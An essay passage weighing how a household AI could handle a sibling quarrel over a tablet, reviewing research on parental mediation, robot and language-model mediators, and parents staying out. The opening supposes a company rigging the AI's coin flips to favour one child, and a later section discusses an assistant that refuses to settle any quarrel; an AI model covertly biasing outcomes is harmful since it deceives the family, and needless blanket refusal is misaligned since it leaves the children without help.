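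The family would be unlikely to notice if the company had not done this. Suppose the model's flips come up heads 60% of the time and Ana is always heads. She would win about 18 nights in 30, but a fair coin would give her at least that many in 18% of months. Her expected surplus would take about 100 nights to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspecting more than luck. Ben might complain long before then, but his parents would have little reason to believe him. If there is a coin in the house, the AI can suggest flipping it instead, since both children can watch it land.

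## The case for mediating without deciding

Mediation starts by asking Ana and Ben why each of them wants the tablet. A coin toss could settle who goes first, but neither child would understand the other's reasons any better. The mediator controls the conversation, mainly by making sure that each child gets to speak and has to listen, while the children decide what to do about the tablet. An AI that mediates doesn't have to establish whether Ana has homework, because Ben can challenge her about it, and it doesn't need a view on whether children should share their presents. The drawback is that two angry children have to do most of the work of reaching an agreement.

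Mediation also fits what families say they want. Siddiqui and Ross cite research in which children between 4 and 8 preferred to solve sibling problems on their own, while parents preferred to solve them with their children.

### The four stages

Siddiqui and Ross taught mothers a procedure much like the one professional mediators use. In the first stage, the mother explains that she is there to help but won't solve the problem or take sides. She proposes ground rules (no interrupting, no name-calling, no blaming) and asks the children to agree to them. In the second, each child describes the dispute while the other listens. The mother restates what each one said and points out anything they both want. In the third, which covers reasons and feelings, she asks each child what they were hoping for and why, and she may have them repeat each other's points or imagine being in the other's place.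 The children don't propose solutions until the fourth stage. The mother tests unrealistic ones with "what if" questions and makes sure both children accept the result.

Parents without mediation training tend to go straight to the last stage, finding a solution. In observational studies that Siddiqui and Ross cite, parents who stepped in mostly relied on their authority, suggested a resolution and tried to settle the matter themselves. The untrained mothers in Siddiqui and Ross's own experiment did much the same. When they discussed a recurring quarrel with their children, 54% of their turns were about solutions, compared with 30% for trained mothers, and none of the untrained mothers mentioned ground rules. Telling Ben "Let your sister finish her homework, then you can have it" is quick and sensible, but it skips the first three stages of mediation.

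### What an hour of training changed

The researchers randomly assigned half of the 48 Canadian families in the experiment to the training, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Each mother practiced by mediating invented quarrels in which the researcher played the children.

Over the following week, the trained mothers reported mediating an average of 2.52 conflicts and adjudicating 0.19, while the untrained mothers reported roughly the reverse. The trained mothers' children rated how they had handled quarrels that week more favorably than children in the control group did. The mothers' own answers to the same questions barely differed between the groups, which is odd if the trained mothers' behavior changed as much as they reported by phone.

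Each mother then named a recurring quarrel, and she and the children tried to resolve it in a playroom at the university. More than half of these quarrels were entitlement disputes. The mother's idea led to the resolution in eight control families and one mediation family. The younger child's idea did so in one control family and seven mediation families. Older children were active in both groups. Of the 24 younger children in each group, 19 in the mediation group talked about feelings, compared with two in the control group. The younger children's participation is the most encouraging part of the study for a case like Ben's, because an 8-year-old can easily take over a discussion with a 5-year-old.

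The evidence that mediation led to better agreements is weaker. Twelve mediation families and six control families reached what the researchers called a relationship compromise, in which they agreed to consider each other's feelings and behave differently so that the quarrel wouldn't recur, but the difference fell short of statistical significance (p = .068). Control families compromised on the issue itself slightly more often, 15 against 12, and more than three-quarters of the participants in both groups were satisfied with the discussion. A month later, mothers in 10 mediation families and 14 control families reported that the quarrel had come back, but this difference wasn't significant either. The training changed how the children reached an agreement, but it may not have made the agreement last.

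Mediation also did less to help families understand the younger child's reasons. Mothers and younger siblings in the mediation group were better at naming the older child's reasons, but families in the two groups were about equally poor at naming the younger child's. Siddiqui and Ross suggest that the younger children may not have been sure of their own reasons. If a mediator asks Ben why he wants the tablet, he may have no answer beyond "because I want it".

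The conditions favored mediation more than an ordinary evening would. The children were discussing a quarrel rather than having one. All but one of the mothers were married, and 77% had completed college or university. The mothers provided both the reports from home and the one-month follow-up, and they knew whether they had been trained.

Mediation also takes longer. The mediated discussions took almost 8 minutes on average, compared with about 5 in the control group. At the rate of quarreling that Kramer cites for very young siblings, mediating every dispute would leave no time for anything else, so a parent has to save mediation for a few quarrels. A smart speaker doesn't have this limit, but Ana and Ben have only 60 minutes before dinner and would rather not spend eight of them discussing a dispute.

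### Effects over weeks and months

Smith and Ross (2007) repeated the experiment with more training and with fathers as well as mothers. They randomly assigned 48 families with children between 5 and 10 to a mediation group or a control group. Parents in the mediation group reported that their children used more constructive strategies, compromised more often and decided the outcome themselves more often. The researchers also watched the children negotiate a recurrent conflict on their own. Children from mediation families were less negative, knew more about how their sibling saw things and better understood how blame depends on a person's interpretation of what happened.

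Most of these gains were modest. In their systematic review, *The State of Interventions for Sibling Conflict and Aggression*, Tucker and Finkelhor (2015) give effect sizes from .08 for apologies to .49 for resolutions by the children, which they class as small. They also note that the quality of the sibling relationship didn't improve. In the 2004 experiment, the largest effect they list, 2.08, was on the mothers' use of mediation techniques, so training parents to mediate evidently changes the parents much more than the children.

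Ross and Lazinski (2014) followed families for longer, with children aged 3½ to 11. They filmed parents and children negotiating 3 and 7 weeks after the training, and the children negotiating alone 7 months later. Trained parents talked more about the children's emotions, blamed them less and proposed fewer solutions. Their children were more likely to ask each other for plans and to come up with their own. The younger child again gained the most. Both siblings talked more about what the younger one wanted and felt, and they more often resolved the issue in a way that gave the younger one what he or she wanted. This is good if older children usually get too much, but it would be less welcome in a family where the younger child already wins by crying.

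These results support teaching parents to mediate in ordinary families, but Tucker and Finkelhor found little evidence beyond that. Their search found only five suitable experiments on reducing sibling conflict, with between 20 and 95 families each. None recruited parents seeking help for a serious problem. Three of the programs taught the children directly, and sibling relationships improved in the two where researchers measured them. Both had advertised for parents who wanted their children to get along better, so the families may have been unusually motivated. Still, a household AI might do more for Ana and Ben by teaching them to negotiate on a quiet afternoon than by mediating when they are already shouting.

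### A robot that interrupts

A machine has mediated between young children in at least one experiment. Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018), in *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, had 32 pairs of children aged 3 to 6 play for 50 minutes with Keepon, a small yellow robot that can nod, rock and look around. The researchers provoked quarrels by providing too few toys, such as one controller for a remote-control car. Keepon led the session and announced when to change activities in both groups of pairs. In one, the mediation group, it also stepped in where possible when the children began to quarrel over an object.

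The researchers had told these children to expect a whistle if a conflict occurred. Keepon then said, "Stop. I see a conflict happening," and asked how everyone could get what they wanted. If the children had no plan, it suggested some. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) explains that the steps came from a school program called Teaching Students to be Peacemakers. They included saying what you want, why you want it and how you feel.

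In *How a Social Robot Helped Kids Fight Less*, Travers (2018) reports that children were about four times as likely to resolve a conflict constructively when a robot mediated. They took turns, traded, shared or agreed to play rock-paper-scissors. The control group had the same robot in the room, so the excitement of meeting one can't explain the difference. But if children this young rarely resolve such conflicts constructively by themselves, they might still do so less than half the time with the robot's help.

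Shen and her colleagues concluded that one of the robot's key functions was to successfully flag the start of a conflict. *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2025) describes the noise as disrupting the flow of the argument, which is a plausible reason it mattered so much. A 4-year-old with both hands on a toy car won't answer a question about feelings until something makes him look up. An early signal may also reach the children before one of them hits the other or runs off with the car.

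This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden operator watched and listened to the children through Keepon's cameras and microphone and judged when a quarrel had begun. The study therefore doesn't show that a machine can tell when to start mediating. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* lists timing, pacing and the messiness of natural dialogue among the things an autonomous version would have to handle. An experimenter also stayed in the room throughout, and most of the children came from middle- or high-income homes.

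Shrestha and her colleagues made the child the mediator instead. Twelve pupils aged 9 to 11 guided two imaginary classmates, Nova and Dali, through a scripted conflict. The classmates were small crocheted robots for half of the pupils, and voices and pictures on a screen for the rest. The pupils filled gaps in the mediator's lines by choosing from three options. One gap tested whether they had noticed that Nova and Dali wanted to stop being friends. Its options included "be friends again", the sort of answer a good mediator needs to resist.

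All 12 pupils gave positive feedback, and some said they had learned how to help friends who were arguing. But both groups improved by an average of only 0.2 questions out of five on a short quiz about mediation, and the robots made no significant difference. With six pupils per group and a single session, the study could have missed a real effect. Several pupils read the script aloud slowly, which may also have affected the results. Ben is too young for an exercise like this, though Ana might manage a spoken version.

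Some older evidence suggests that children bring mediation skills home. Gentry and Benenson (1992) interviewed 27 pupils in grades 4 to 6 who had trained as mediators at school, and also interviewed their parents. Both groups reported that quarrels with siblings had become less frequent and less intense. The study had no control group, and children who have just completed a mediation program may be inclined to say it worked.

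### Language models as mediators

A language model can respond to what children say, which a script can't. *Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent test with children, used an invented quarrel. A child joins a group chat with two AI characters, Sagi and Reut, in which Sagi refuses to invite his friend Reut to a "boys only" birthday party. A third character, Lilo, coaches the child with a traffic light. Red prompts the child to stop and notice the effect of a message, yellow prompts the child to consider the other side, and green comes with praise for a good reply. A separate AI agent reads each turn and decides whether Lilo should step in.

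After using Lilo, 28 Israeli children aged 9 to 11 felt significantly more able to cope with unpleasant messages aimed at themselves or another child. They didn't find it significantly easier to recognize such messages. The study had no comparison group, and children who feel able to handle a quarrel may not handle it well. Lilo also coached one child at a time through a dispute with characters who couldn't be hurt, whereas mediating between Ana and Ben would mean keeping the trust of two real children who want opposite things.

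Studies that didn't involve children have tested actual mediation. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) assigned disputants a language model, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and it sent significantly more messages suggesting trade-offs. It may also have been better at helping people find agreements that benefited both sides, though that result was only marginally significant.

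That habit could be a drawback with children, though two adults may be glad of a trade-off they hadn't thought of. Ross and Lazinski's trained parents proposed fewer solutions than untrained ones, which probably gave the younger children room to propose their own. A language model that offers Ana and Ben a clever schedule after hearing one sentence from each has gone straight to the fourth stage, as untrained parents do. Keepon's order seems better, so the AI should ask the children for ideas first and make suggestions only if they have none.

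*From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) used simulated users to test whether language models could calm online flame wars. It found "promising yet uneven" abilities, and models such as GPT and Claude consistently outperformed open-source ones. Current models are stronger than those it tested, but the evidence is still weak for children, mainly because a model in a flame war receives the whole argument in writing, with a name on every message, while a model in a playroom has to work from noisy audio.

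### Ana, Ben and the hungry fish

Ana has asked the AI who is right. It could say, "I can't pick who's right, but I can help you two make a plan. One person talks and the other one listens. OK, Ana? OK, Ben?" A 5-year-old probably won't sit through a longer first stage. If both agree, the AI asks Ben to start, since Ana already had a say when she asked the question.

Ben says he wants the tablet. The AI asks what he wants to do with it, and he says his fish in a game is hungry. Ana says it isn't even a real fish. "Ben's still talking," the AI says. "You're next." Ana says she has 20 minutes of homework and that last time she got in trouble for finishing late. The AI asks Ben what Ana needs the tablet for, and he says, "Homework." It asks Ana what Ben is worried about, and she sighs and says, "His fish."

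"Ana wants to finish her homework, and Ben wants to feed his fish," says the AI. "Dinner is in one hour. What could you do?" Ana suggests that Ben feed the fish quickly now, before she does her homework. Ben says he wants to play too, and Ana tells him he can have the tablet when she's done. The AI asks, "What if Ben feeds the fish and doesn't want to stop?" Ben asks for a beep when it's time to stop. They settle on 5 minutes for the fish, 20 for homework and the rest of the hour for Ben, and the AI checks with each of them before it sets the timer.

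Ben and Ana each end up with 40 minutes, counting the 20 Ana had earlier. The totals are the same as under the AI's ruling, but here the order depended on the fish, which the AI would never have heard about if it had only done the arithmetic. Ana also came up with most of the plan herself, so she may be less likely to complain about it at minute 26.

The AI in this exchange doesn't claim to be sad that the children are fighting, because such a claim may not help. When researchers used robots to teach social and emotional skills, the robots that stuck to facts did as well as or better than those that made up feelings and experiences, according to UChicago News' *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend to be human?* The researchers found that the made-up details may have distracted pupils or made them less comfortable using the language of the lesson.

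A real child would be harder to mediate with than the invented Ben, because he might answer every question with "It's my turn," cry, or feed the fish for 40 minutes.

### Being asked and stepping in

Flagging the start of a quarrel seems to have been the most important thing Keepon did, and it is the hardest to copy at home because a smart speaker that waits for its wake word can't do it. By the time Ana asks who is right, the children have probably been arguing for a while, and Ana has chosen when to involve the AI. The AI can still flag the quarrel late by responding to both children ("It sounds like you two disagree. Can you both stop for a second?") rather than answering only Ana.

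The alternative, a device that listens all the time and steps in uninvited, would help a child who is too young or too upset to ask. But it would require the company to analyze everything the family says near the device. The device would also have to distinguish a quarrel from a loud game, and children at play shout "Give it back!" and "I'm going to eat you!" when there is no conflict. *Social Mediation through Robots* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on robots that try to improve how groups interact, names perceiving complex relations between people as a key challenge.

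Even a good quarrel detector would interrupt a lot of games. Suppose it checks every minute of an hour in which three quarrels begin, catches 90% of them and mistakes 5% of the other 57 minutes for a quarrel. It would step in correctly 2.7 times on average and wrongly 2.85 times, so more than half of its interruptions would be mistakes. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce the false alarms, but the device would then respond later, after the quarrel has become obvious. Children who hear "I see a conflict happening" in the middle of a game will soon learn to ignore it.

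The children in Keepon's mediation group had also agreed to play with the robot and knew what the whistle meant. Parents and children could similarly agree on a phrase that either child can use to call for help, such as "Time for talking." The AI would lose the early warning, but it would listen much less, and Ben could start the process as easily as Ana. This seems the better default unless a family has asked for more.

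### Two young voices

Once the conversation begins, the AI has to make the children take turns, but it may not hear them properly. Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with young children than with adults, and it has even more trouble when two children shout over each other. If the AI attributes Ana's "OK, fine" to Ben, it may announce an agreement that he never made.

Human mediators repeat what each child said to show that they have listened and to clarify it. Doing the same also lets an AI check that it heard correctly. "Ben, you want to feed your fish. Is that right?" gives him a chance to correct any mistake before anyone relies on it. The AI should also ask each child by name to confirm the final plan, and should not take silence as a yes or a no.

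Pauses are another problem. A 5-year-old often stops in the middle of a sentence to find a word. An assistant that treats a short silence as the end of a turn will cut Ben off and move on to Ana, who speaks more fluently, breaking its own rule against interrupting. It should therefore wait longer for Ben, though a long wait gives Ana a chance to start talking. Slow replies from the assistant also leave silences. Elbaum and her colleagues acknowledge that splitting Lilo's work among several agents may delay its answers. A three-second delay hardly matters in a typed chat, but here it gives Ana enough time to grab the tablet.

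### When one child won't take part

Mediation needs both children, and one of them often has a good reason to refuse. If Ana is holding the tablet, she keeps it until they agree, so she can win by refusing to talk or by talking very slowly. A mother can put the tablet on top of the fridge until they have finished. An assistant usually can't take it away, and if the parents let it lock the tablet remotely, doing so would impose an outcome, at least temporarily.

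The AI could announce what will happen if the children can't agree, such as a coin toss for the first turn. This would put some pressure on a child who is stalling, but a child who likes the odds of the toss would have less reason to compromise. The AI should announce the fallback before either child makes an offer, and both children should accept it along with the ground rules.

A child may also refuse because they are too upset to talk. The script that Siddiqui and Ross gave mothers advises trying mediation later if the children are too emotional or keep breaking the rules. An AI can easily follow that advice by saying, "Let's stop. You can ask me again after dinner." But if the children can't leave the tablet alone until then, a parent has to deal with it.

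Some disputes shouldn't be negotiated. If Ben snatches a toy that Ana was playing with and they compromise on half the afternoon each, he has gained half an afternoon with it by snatching. A parent would tell him to give it back first. The problem is more serious when one child is afraid of the other, because the frightened child may agree to anything, and the AI shouldn't mediate then. Even in a milder case, an AI that hears only that a child is willing to share can't easily tell whether the child is being generous or giving in.

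Ana may also not want a mediator. She asked who was right, and telling her to listen to her brother doesn't answer that. Younger children may feel this more strongly. In Siddiqui and Ross's control group, 75% of the younger siblings said that parents should resolve recurring disputes, compared with 33% of those whose mothers had mediated for a week. Some children evidently come to like deciding for themselves once they have tried it, so the AI has reason to offer mediation. If Ana says, "No, just tell us," it can offer the coin toss instead. If she or Ben turns that down too, it should stop asking questions, because by then it has become part of the quarrel.

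## The case for staying out or sending children to a parent

Once Ana and Ben have turned down both a mediator and a coin toss, the AI can still refuse to deal with the quarrel, either by telling them to work it out themselves or by telling them to ask a parent. People who dislike the idea of a machine judging children may recommend both, but the arguments for the two options conflict. The argument for leaving it to the children is that they learn by settling their own quarrels, and a parent's ruling would interfere with that as much as a machine's would. Sending them to a parent assumes that ruling on quarrels is a parent's job, which a parent can't do if the children are left to settle the quarrel themselves.

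### Attention as a reward for fighting

The best-known argument for staying out comes from the psychiatrist Rudolf Dreikurs. In *Learning to Live Together in a Democracy* (1969), he named attention as the first of four goals behind young children's misbehavior. He argued that children prefer to get attention pleasantly but will provoke adults rather than be ignored. Adults who respond by nagging and lecturing give children the attention they wanted, and a mother who comes running when her son screams teaches him to scream.

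Dreikurs also thought that a parent who interferes in a fight takes away a chance to learn, according to a passage quoted on the website of IAHIP, an Irish psychotherapists' association. In *Realization of Equality in the Home*, he argued that adults intensify the contest between siblings by dwelling on which child is good and which is bad. An AI that tells Ana she is right may do the same.

He still wanted families to discuss their conflicts, but at a weekly family council where everyone has a right to be heard and a duty to listen. "Most talk is done in the moment of conflict when nobody listens," he said. A household AI could follow this advice by offering to add the argument about the tablet to the agenda for Sunday's council.

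The evidence that children fight for attention is mixed. Siddiqui and Ross cite a study in which siblings were more hostile to each other when their mother was present than when she was absent. In another study they cite, fourth- and fifth-graders said they rarely fought for their parents' attention, and parents of younger children didn't think theirs did either. Children may not know why they fight, so their denials are weak evidence. Some clinicians still find the idea useful. One suggests in the Child Mind Institute's *When Siblings Won't Stop Fighting* that siblings who suddenly start fighting over a toy after a peaceful spell may really want their parents' attention.

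The argument is weaker against a machine, because a ruling from a speaker doesn't give Ana any of her mother's attention and so should reward fighting less than her mother's ruling would. But Kids Court played the sounds of a bugle and a gavel for quarreling children, and a bored child might well start a fight to hear them. The argument is strongest against sending the children to a parent, because that gets them the attention Dreikurs wanted parents to withhold.

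### Bargaining between equals

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave a different reason for leaving children to themselves. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he questioned children about the rules of marbles and about stories involving punishment and unequal shares. Younger children tended to treat rules as fixed and handed down by adults, while older ones increasingly saw them as agreements that players could change if everyone consented.

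Piaget attributed the change to children's dealings with one another. A child can't bargain with a parent as an equal, so a parent's rulings mainly teach the child to obey. Children of similar standing can't simply give each other orders. Each has to offer something the other could accept, and Piaget thought children got much of their sense of justice from doing this. His argument also counts against a machine's rulings if children treat the machine as an authority. A coin toss that both children have agreed to is compatible with his argument, because agreeing on a rule is the kind of practice he had in mind.

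But brothers and sisters are often not equals. Ana is three years older than Ben, argues better and owns the tablet, so bargaining with her may teach him about power rather than the justice Piaget had in mind. The Family Institute's *Stay Out of It* (2020), which urges parents to let children fight things out, includes among the benefits the useful lesson that someone bigger might punch you in the arm if you provoke them.

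Young siblings also bargain less than the argument requires. Kramer and colleagues cite a study in which 5-year-olds and their younger siblings mostly traded assertions and rarely tried to compromise or explain what they wanted. The University of New Hampshire bulletin lists listening, cooperation and seeing another person's point of view among the skills children can learn during sibling conflict, but they probably learn these sooner if somebody has shown them how.

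### When parents ignored the quarrel

Kramer and colleagues' study is the most useful evidence on staying out, because they recorded what parents did instead of asking them. The recordings captured about 2.6 extended quarrels per 45-minute session. Mothers ignored about 45% of the quarrels and fathers about 56%.

The researchers called this passive non-intervention. They distinguished it from active non-intervention, in which a parent tells the children to solve the problem themselves and offers help if they can't. The difference matters because, as Kramer says in Northeastern University's *Help your children get along (while keeping your own sanity intact)*, children may assume their parents think fighting is fine if nobody comes to say otherwise. She recommends letting children know that you can hear them, encouraging them to work it out and offering help. This is sensible advice, but her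 study could hardly test it because parents used active non-intervention only eight times, compared with 323 times when they ignored quarrels.

Further conflict tended to follow quarrels that parents ignored, but not quarrels where parents helped the children talk or solve the problem together. When mothers used threats, distraction or orders to stop, more conflict tended to follow in younger pairs but not in older ones.

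The link between parents staying out and how siblings treated each other also varied with the children's ages. The researchers divided the pairs by whether the older child was above or below about 7, which would put Ana and Ben in the older group. In that group, children whose mothers ignored more quarrels were warmer and more involved with each other (r = .37), and no more hostile. In the younger group, ignoring went with more warmth and more hostility (both r = .62). Fathers' ignoring had no clear relation to warmth or hostility in the older pairs. The study therefore offers some support for leaving children of Ana and Ben's ages alone, but only when the mother was in charge.

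Many of these parents may not have been following Dreikurs. Perozynski and Kramer found that most parents who did nothing thought stepping in worked better. According to Northeastern University, parents told Kramer that they avoided joint problem-solving because they didn't feel confident doing it. Some parents in these studies stayed out because they trusted their children to cope, and others because they had run out of ideas, but both would sound the same on a recording.

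### Later studies and older children

*Parental non-involvement strategy for handling sibling conflict on social avoidance* (Yue, Lu and Ye, 2024) surveyed the parents of 253 kindergarten children who had moved to cities in Fujian, China. Parents who stayed out of sibling conflicts more also reported more conflict between siblings (r = .42) and between themselves and the child (r = .48). But one item on the scale for staying out describes a parent who says "stop it" and carries on with their own business without asking what happened. That parent might be indifferent rather than confident that the children can settle the dispute.

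Shi (2023) studied 30 Chinese families in *Exploring the Association between Sibling Relationship Quality, Parenting Styles, and Theory-of-Mind Development*. The 11- and 12-year-olds whose parents often practised active non-intervention, staying out of disputes because they trusted the children, were better at understanding other people's emotions. But they also got on worse with their siblings in an online drawing game that the researcher observed. With so few families and so many possible correlations, either result could be chance.

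Other studies suggest that how parents get involved matters more than whether they do. In *The role of parents' autonomy support and psychological control*, van der Kaap-Deeder (2021) asked siblings aged 7 to 12 from 205 Belgian families what their parents did during quarrels. Some parents supported the children's autonomy by hearing both of them, taking each one's perspective and encouraging them to find a solution together. Children who reported more of this support felt closer to their sibling, more capable and freer to choose, and in turn were more satisfied with the relationship. Children who reported more blaming and shaming by their fathers were less satisfied with it.

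The case against parents making the decision is stronger for teenagers, but it isn't clearly a case for saying nothing. *Effects of parenting style and involvement in sibling conflict* (Milevsky, Schlechter and Machlev) surveyed 272 students in grades 9 and 11 and found that those whose parents coached them through conflicts reported warmer relations with their siblings. *Chinese Adolescents' Sibling Conflicts* covered 542 families with children of about 12 and found that mothers' guidance was associated with less conflict and authoritarian control with more. *Step in or stay out?* (McHale, Updegraff and colleagues, 2000) studied 185 families with children averaging 15 and 13½ and found that parents who put more weight on autonomy got less involved. In that study, non-involvement included telling siblings to work it out as well as saying nothing.

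A 13-year-old who asks an AI about a fight with her brother may therefore be better off with advice than with a ruling or a refusal, though the same advice might be useless to Ben.

### Why the correlations can't settle it

None of these figures shows that parents cause or stop fights by stepping in. Kramer and colleagues warn that how children are already behaving may influence how parents respond, as well as the other way around.

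In their study, quarrels that parents left alone lasted about 43 seconds on average, compared with 83 seconds when parents helped the children talk and 106 when parents used control. Parents who stepped in did so after about 28 seconds on average, by which time many short quarrels may have ended, so the longer averages don't necessarily mean that parents prolong quarrels.

Suppose that, without intervention, five quarrels would last 20 seconds and five would last 90, and that a mother steps in whenever a quarrel reaches 30 seconds. If she has no effect, the quarrels she enters last more than four times as long as the others. If she halves the remaining minute, they last 60 seconds, which is still three times as long as the others, so she appears to prolong quarrels even though she shortens them.

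The finding that conflict follows a parent's silence has a similar weakness. The researchers checked whether more conflict followed each move in a quarrel that drew no response from a parent. But one angry remark usually leads to another whatever the parent does. The silence might encourage the next remark, or the parent might not have stepped in yet.

A third factor could also cause both the parent's behavior and the children's. Qu, Cao and colleagues (2022) note that researchers have repeatedly linked conflict between parents to conflict between siblings. Parents who are fighting each other may have little patience for settling their children's disputes, and the children may copy the fighting. In Yue and colleagues' survey, the same parent also answered every question, so an exhausted parent might have given gloomy answers throughout. Parents may also describe their own responses too favorably.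 In *Parental Responses to School-aged Children's Sibling Conflict* (2013), parents in 82 families said they used child-centered responses most often, whereas parents in Kramer's audio recordings mostly did nothing.

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. The mediation trials used it, but they compared trained parents with parents who carried on as usual, not with parents told to stay out. They also don't show what happens when a speaker stays out. That differs from a parent staying out, because children don't expect a speaker to object to a fight and so are unlikely to take its silence as permission.

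### Whom families want to decide

Young children preferred to solve sibling problems themselves, but their parents didn't share that preference. This suggests that a child might welcome an AI staying out of a quarrel more than a parent would. In the research that Siddiqui and Ross cite, parents mostly thought it best to get involved when the children were hitting each other or about to.

Siddiqui and Ross got a different answer when they asked about recurring quarrels. Most younger siblings in families without mediation training wanted parents to resolve them, but only 38% of older siblings and 8% of mothers agreed. Mothers most often chose having the children try with a parent's help as needed (46%), an option none of the younger siblings chose.

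The question probably explains part of the difference. The children have failed to settle a quarrel that keeps coming back, and the younger child may have lost it many times. Ana might say that she and Ben can manage when Ben wants his mother, so an AI that asks only Ana whether they need help will get the answer that suits her. The researchers asked only about parents and children, so nobody could choose a smart speaker.

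### What a parent knows

People in that study who wanted parents to decide cited parents' authority and knowledge. Both reasons apply to the dispute over the tablet. Ana's mother knows why she gave Ana the tablet and whether she expects Ana to share it. She can look at the homework. She also sets the limit on Ben's screen time, so she knows what the rule is when she applies it.

A parent also has to deal with the consequences of her decision. If she gives Ben the next turn and Ana's homework is late as a result, Ana will complain, and the parent can make it up to her the next day. The company that made the speaker won't hear about the homework. A child who thinks the AI was unfair can argue only with the AI, which may agree with her without changing anything.

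But parents can misjudge the history between their children, and keep making the same mistake for years. Adlerpedia's *Sibling Rivalry (Competition)* retells a case from Dreikurs's 1964 book *Children: The Challenge*. A boy's younger brother and baby sister kept provoking him, he retaliated, and his parents saw only the retaliation. They had come to see him as the bad child and his brother as the good one. Sending that boy to his parents for a decision would have meant another scolding. An AI with no information about him might at least have asked how the fight started.

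The case weakens the claim that knowing the children always helps, because a parent's knowledge of past quarrels includes the conclusions the parent drew from them. It doesn't show that a machine would judge better.

### What current products do

Companies already defer to parents by letting them choose many of the settings. But the children's settings described earlier for Alexa and Google's assistants mostly concern content, purchases and access, so a parent could use all of them without telling the assistant what to do about a fight over the tablet.

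ConnectSafely's *AI for youth shouldn’t just be powerful, it must be safe* explains that parents can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, restrict features, set quiet hours and get an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress, including possible self-harm. Parents choose quiet hours in advance and the software enforces them, so they could prevent an argument about using a chatbot at bedtime, but they wouldn't help with an argument about whose turn it is at five o'clock.

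Developers also publish rules for how a model should talk to minors. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17, including putting safety first, encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources, and neither condescending to teenagers nor treating them as adults. The announcement lists higher-risk subjects such as self-harm, dangerous activities and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior, but it does not mention family quarrels.

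The principles could support different answers to a 14-year-old who asks whether her brother should give back her charger. Their emphasis on offline relationships favors telling her to talk to her brother or a parent, but sending her to her mother over a charger might well seem condescending. The principles give even less guidance for Ana and Ben, because both are well below ChatGPT's minimum age. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, urges developers to be more protective with younger users. A cautious company might apply that advice by making its assistant refuse to settle any quarrel, although refusing also affects the children.

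### The effects of a refusal

If Ana is holding the tablet when the speaker says "I can't take sides," she keeps it, so a refusal that may sound neutral has the same practical result as ruling for her. Older siblings tended to dominate younger ones when parents stayed out of disputes, so the child who gains from a refusal will often be the one who needed restraining.

Sending the children to a parent avoids this only if a parent is available. Ana's mother may be on a work call or in the shower, or she may not be home yet and a babysitter may be in charge. The AI should say "the grown-up looking after you" unless it knows who is home. The advice also fails if a child is complaining about that person.

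Parents may also not want every quarrel referred to them. At the rate Kramer and colleagues recorded, a speaker that referred each extended quarrel to a parent would do so about every 17 minutes, and the parents in their study would have let roughly half of those quarrels pass. Referrals would be less frequent in practice, because the study's visits took place at a quarrelsome time of day and children won't take every fight to the speaker. But a parent who gets three referrals while making dinner will probably start saying "Work it out yourselves," and the children's dispute will still be unsettled.

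A child who hears "Ask your parents" every time will probably stop listening. She already knows she could ask them, and she may have gone to the AI because they were busy or because she expected them to say no. If another chatbot in the house will give her a verdict, she can ask that one instead. Refusing then keeps the first company from giving a bad ruling, but the children may still get one.

A more specific referral would be harder to dismiss. If the AI says "Ask Mom if Ana has to share the tablet," the children know which question they can't settle between themselves, and their mother can answer it without stopping what she is doing.

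### Ana and Ben with an hour to go

An AI that followed Dreikurs and Piaget would leave the decision to the children. Rather than say nothing, it could borrow from Kramer's advice and say, "You two can try to work this out. I'll check in five minutes, and you can ask for help before that." A parent who says this has watched her children for years. The AI has much less reason to be confident that they can work it out, so it should check when it said it would, and ask Ben as well as Ana.

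The children have time to try settling it themselves. If they take ten minutes to agree, 50 minutes remain, enough for Ana's 20 minutes of homework and 30 minutes for Ben. If they argue for 40 minutes, the homework only just fits and Ben gets nothing. Ana can wait longer than Ben while she has the tablet, so the AI shouldn't leave them to work it out alone for long.

An AI that treated the decision as a parent's job would send the children to their mother straight away. If she is in the kitchen, this is probably the quickest way to a good answer, because she can settle several things in one sentence that the AI would have to assume. But if she is on a call until dinner, sending them to her leaves Ana with the tablet for the whole hour. The AI could suggest putting the tablet on the counter until their mother is free, but Ana has little reason to agree, and she may not finish her homework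 if she does.

The two approaches work better in sequence, with the children trying to settle the dispute first and the parent deciding if they fail. The AI can also ask the mother whether her answer is a rule for other evenings. If she says that Ana's homework always comes first and Ben gets the tablet afterward, the AI can remember that and won't have to send the children to her tomorrow.

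## Whether the AI can know what happened

A rule that Ana's homework comes first helps only if the AI knows whether she has any. People who want household AI to give rulings must assume it can find out enough to judge. It needs to know much less to toss a coin or mediate.

Whether a child has done their homework is one of the easier facts to establish, because an adult could check it later. If the parents let the assistant read the tablet's screen-time record, it could check how long the tablet had been in use that day, but not who had used it. When children quarrel about who grabbed, who pushed or who promised what, the only evidence is usually what they say.

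### How children describe their own quarrels

Wilson, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Young Children's Personal Accounts of Their Sibling Disputes*, interviewed 40 pairs of siblings separately about the same disputes. The older children averaged 7.0 years and the younger ones 4.4. Both age groups said their sibling had done worse things than they had. They also denied or justified their own serious offenses more often than their sibling's. The younger children relied more on denial, while the older ones gave more justifications, and more complex ones.

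Ross, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Shading the Truth*, asked siblings between 4½ and 9½ about good and bad actions in past conflicts, including some actions that hadn't happened. The children credited more of the good actions to themselves than to their siblings. Younger siblings denied their bad actions, while older siblings admitted theirs when asked but volunteered an explanation, and left those actions out when they told the story themselves. Partly because children also differed in how quickly they gave accurate and inaccurate answers, the researchers suggest that some of the bias comes from trying to make a good impression.

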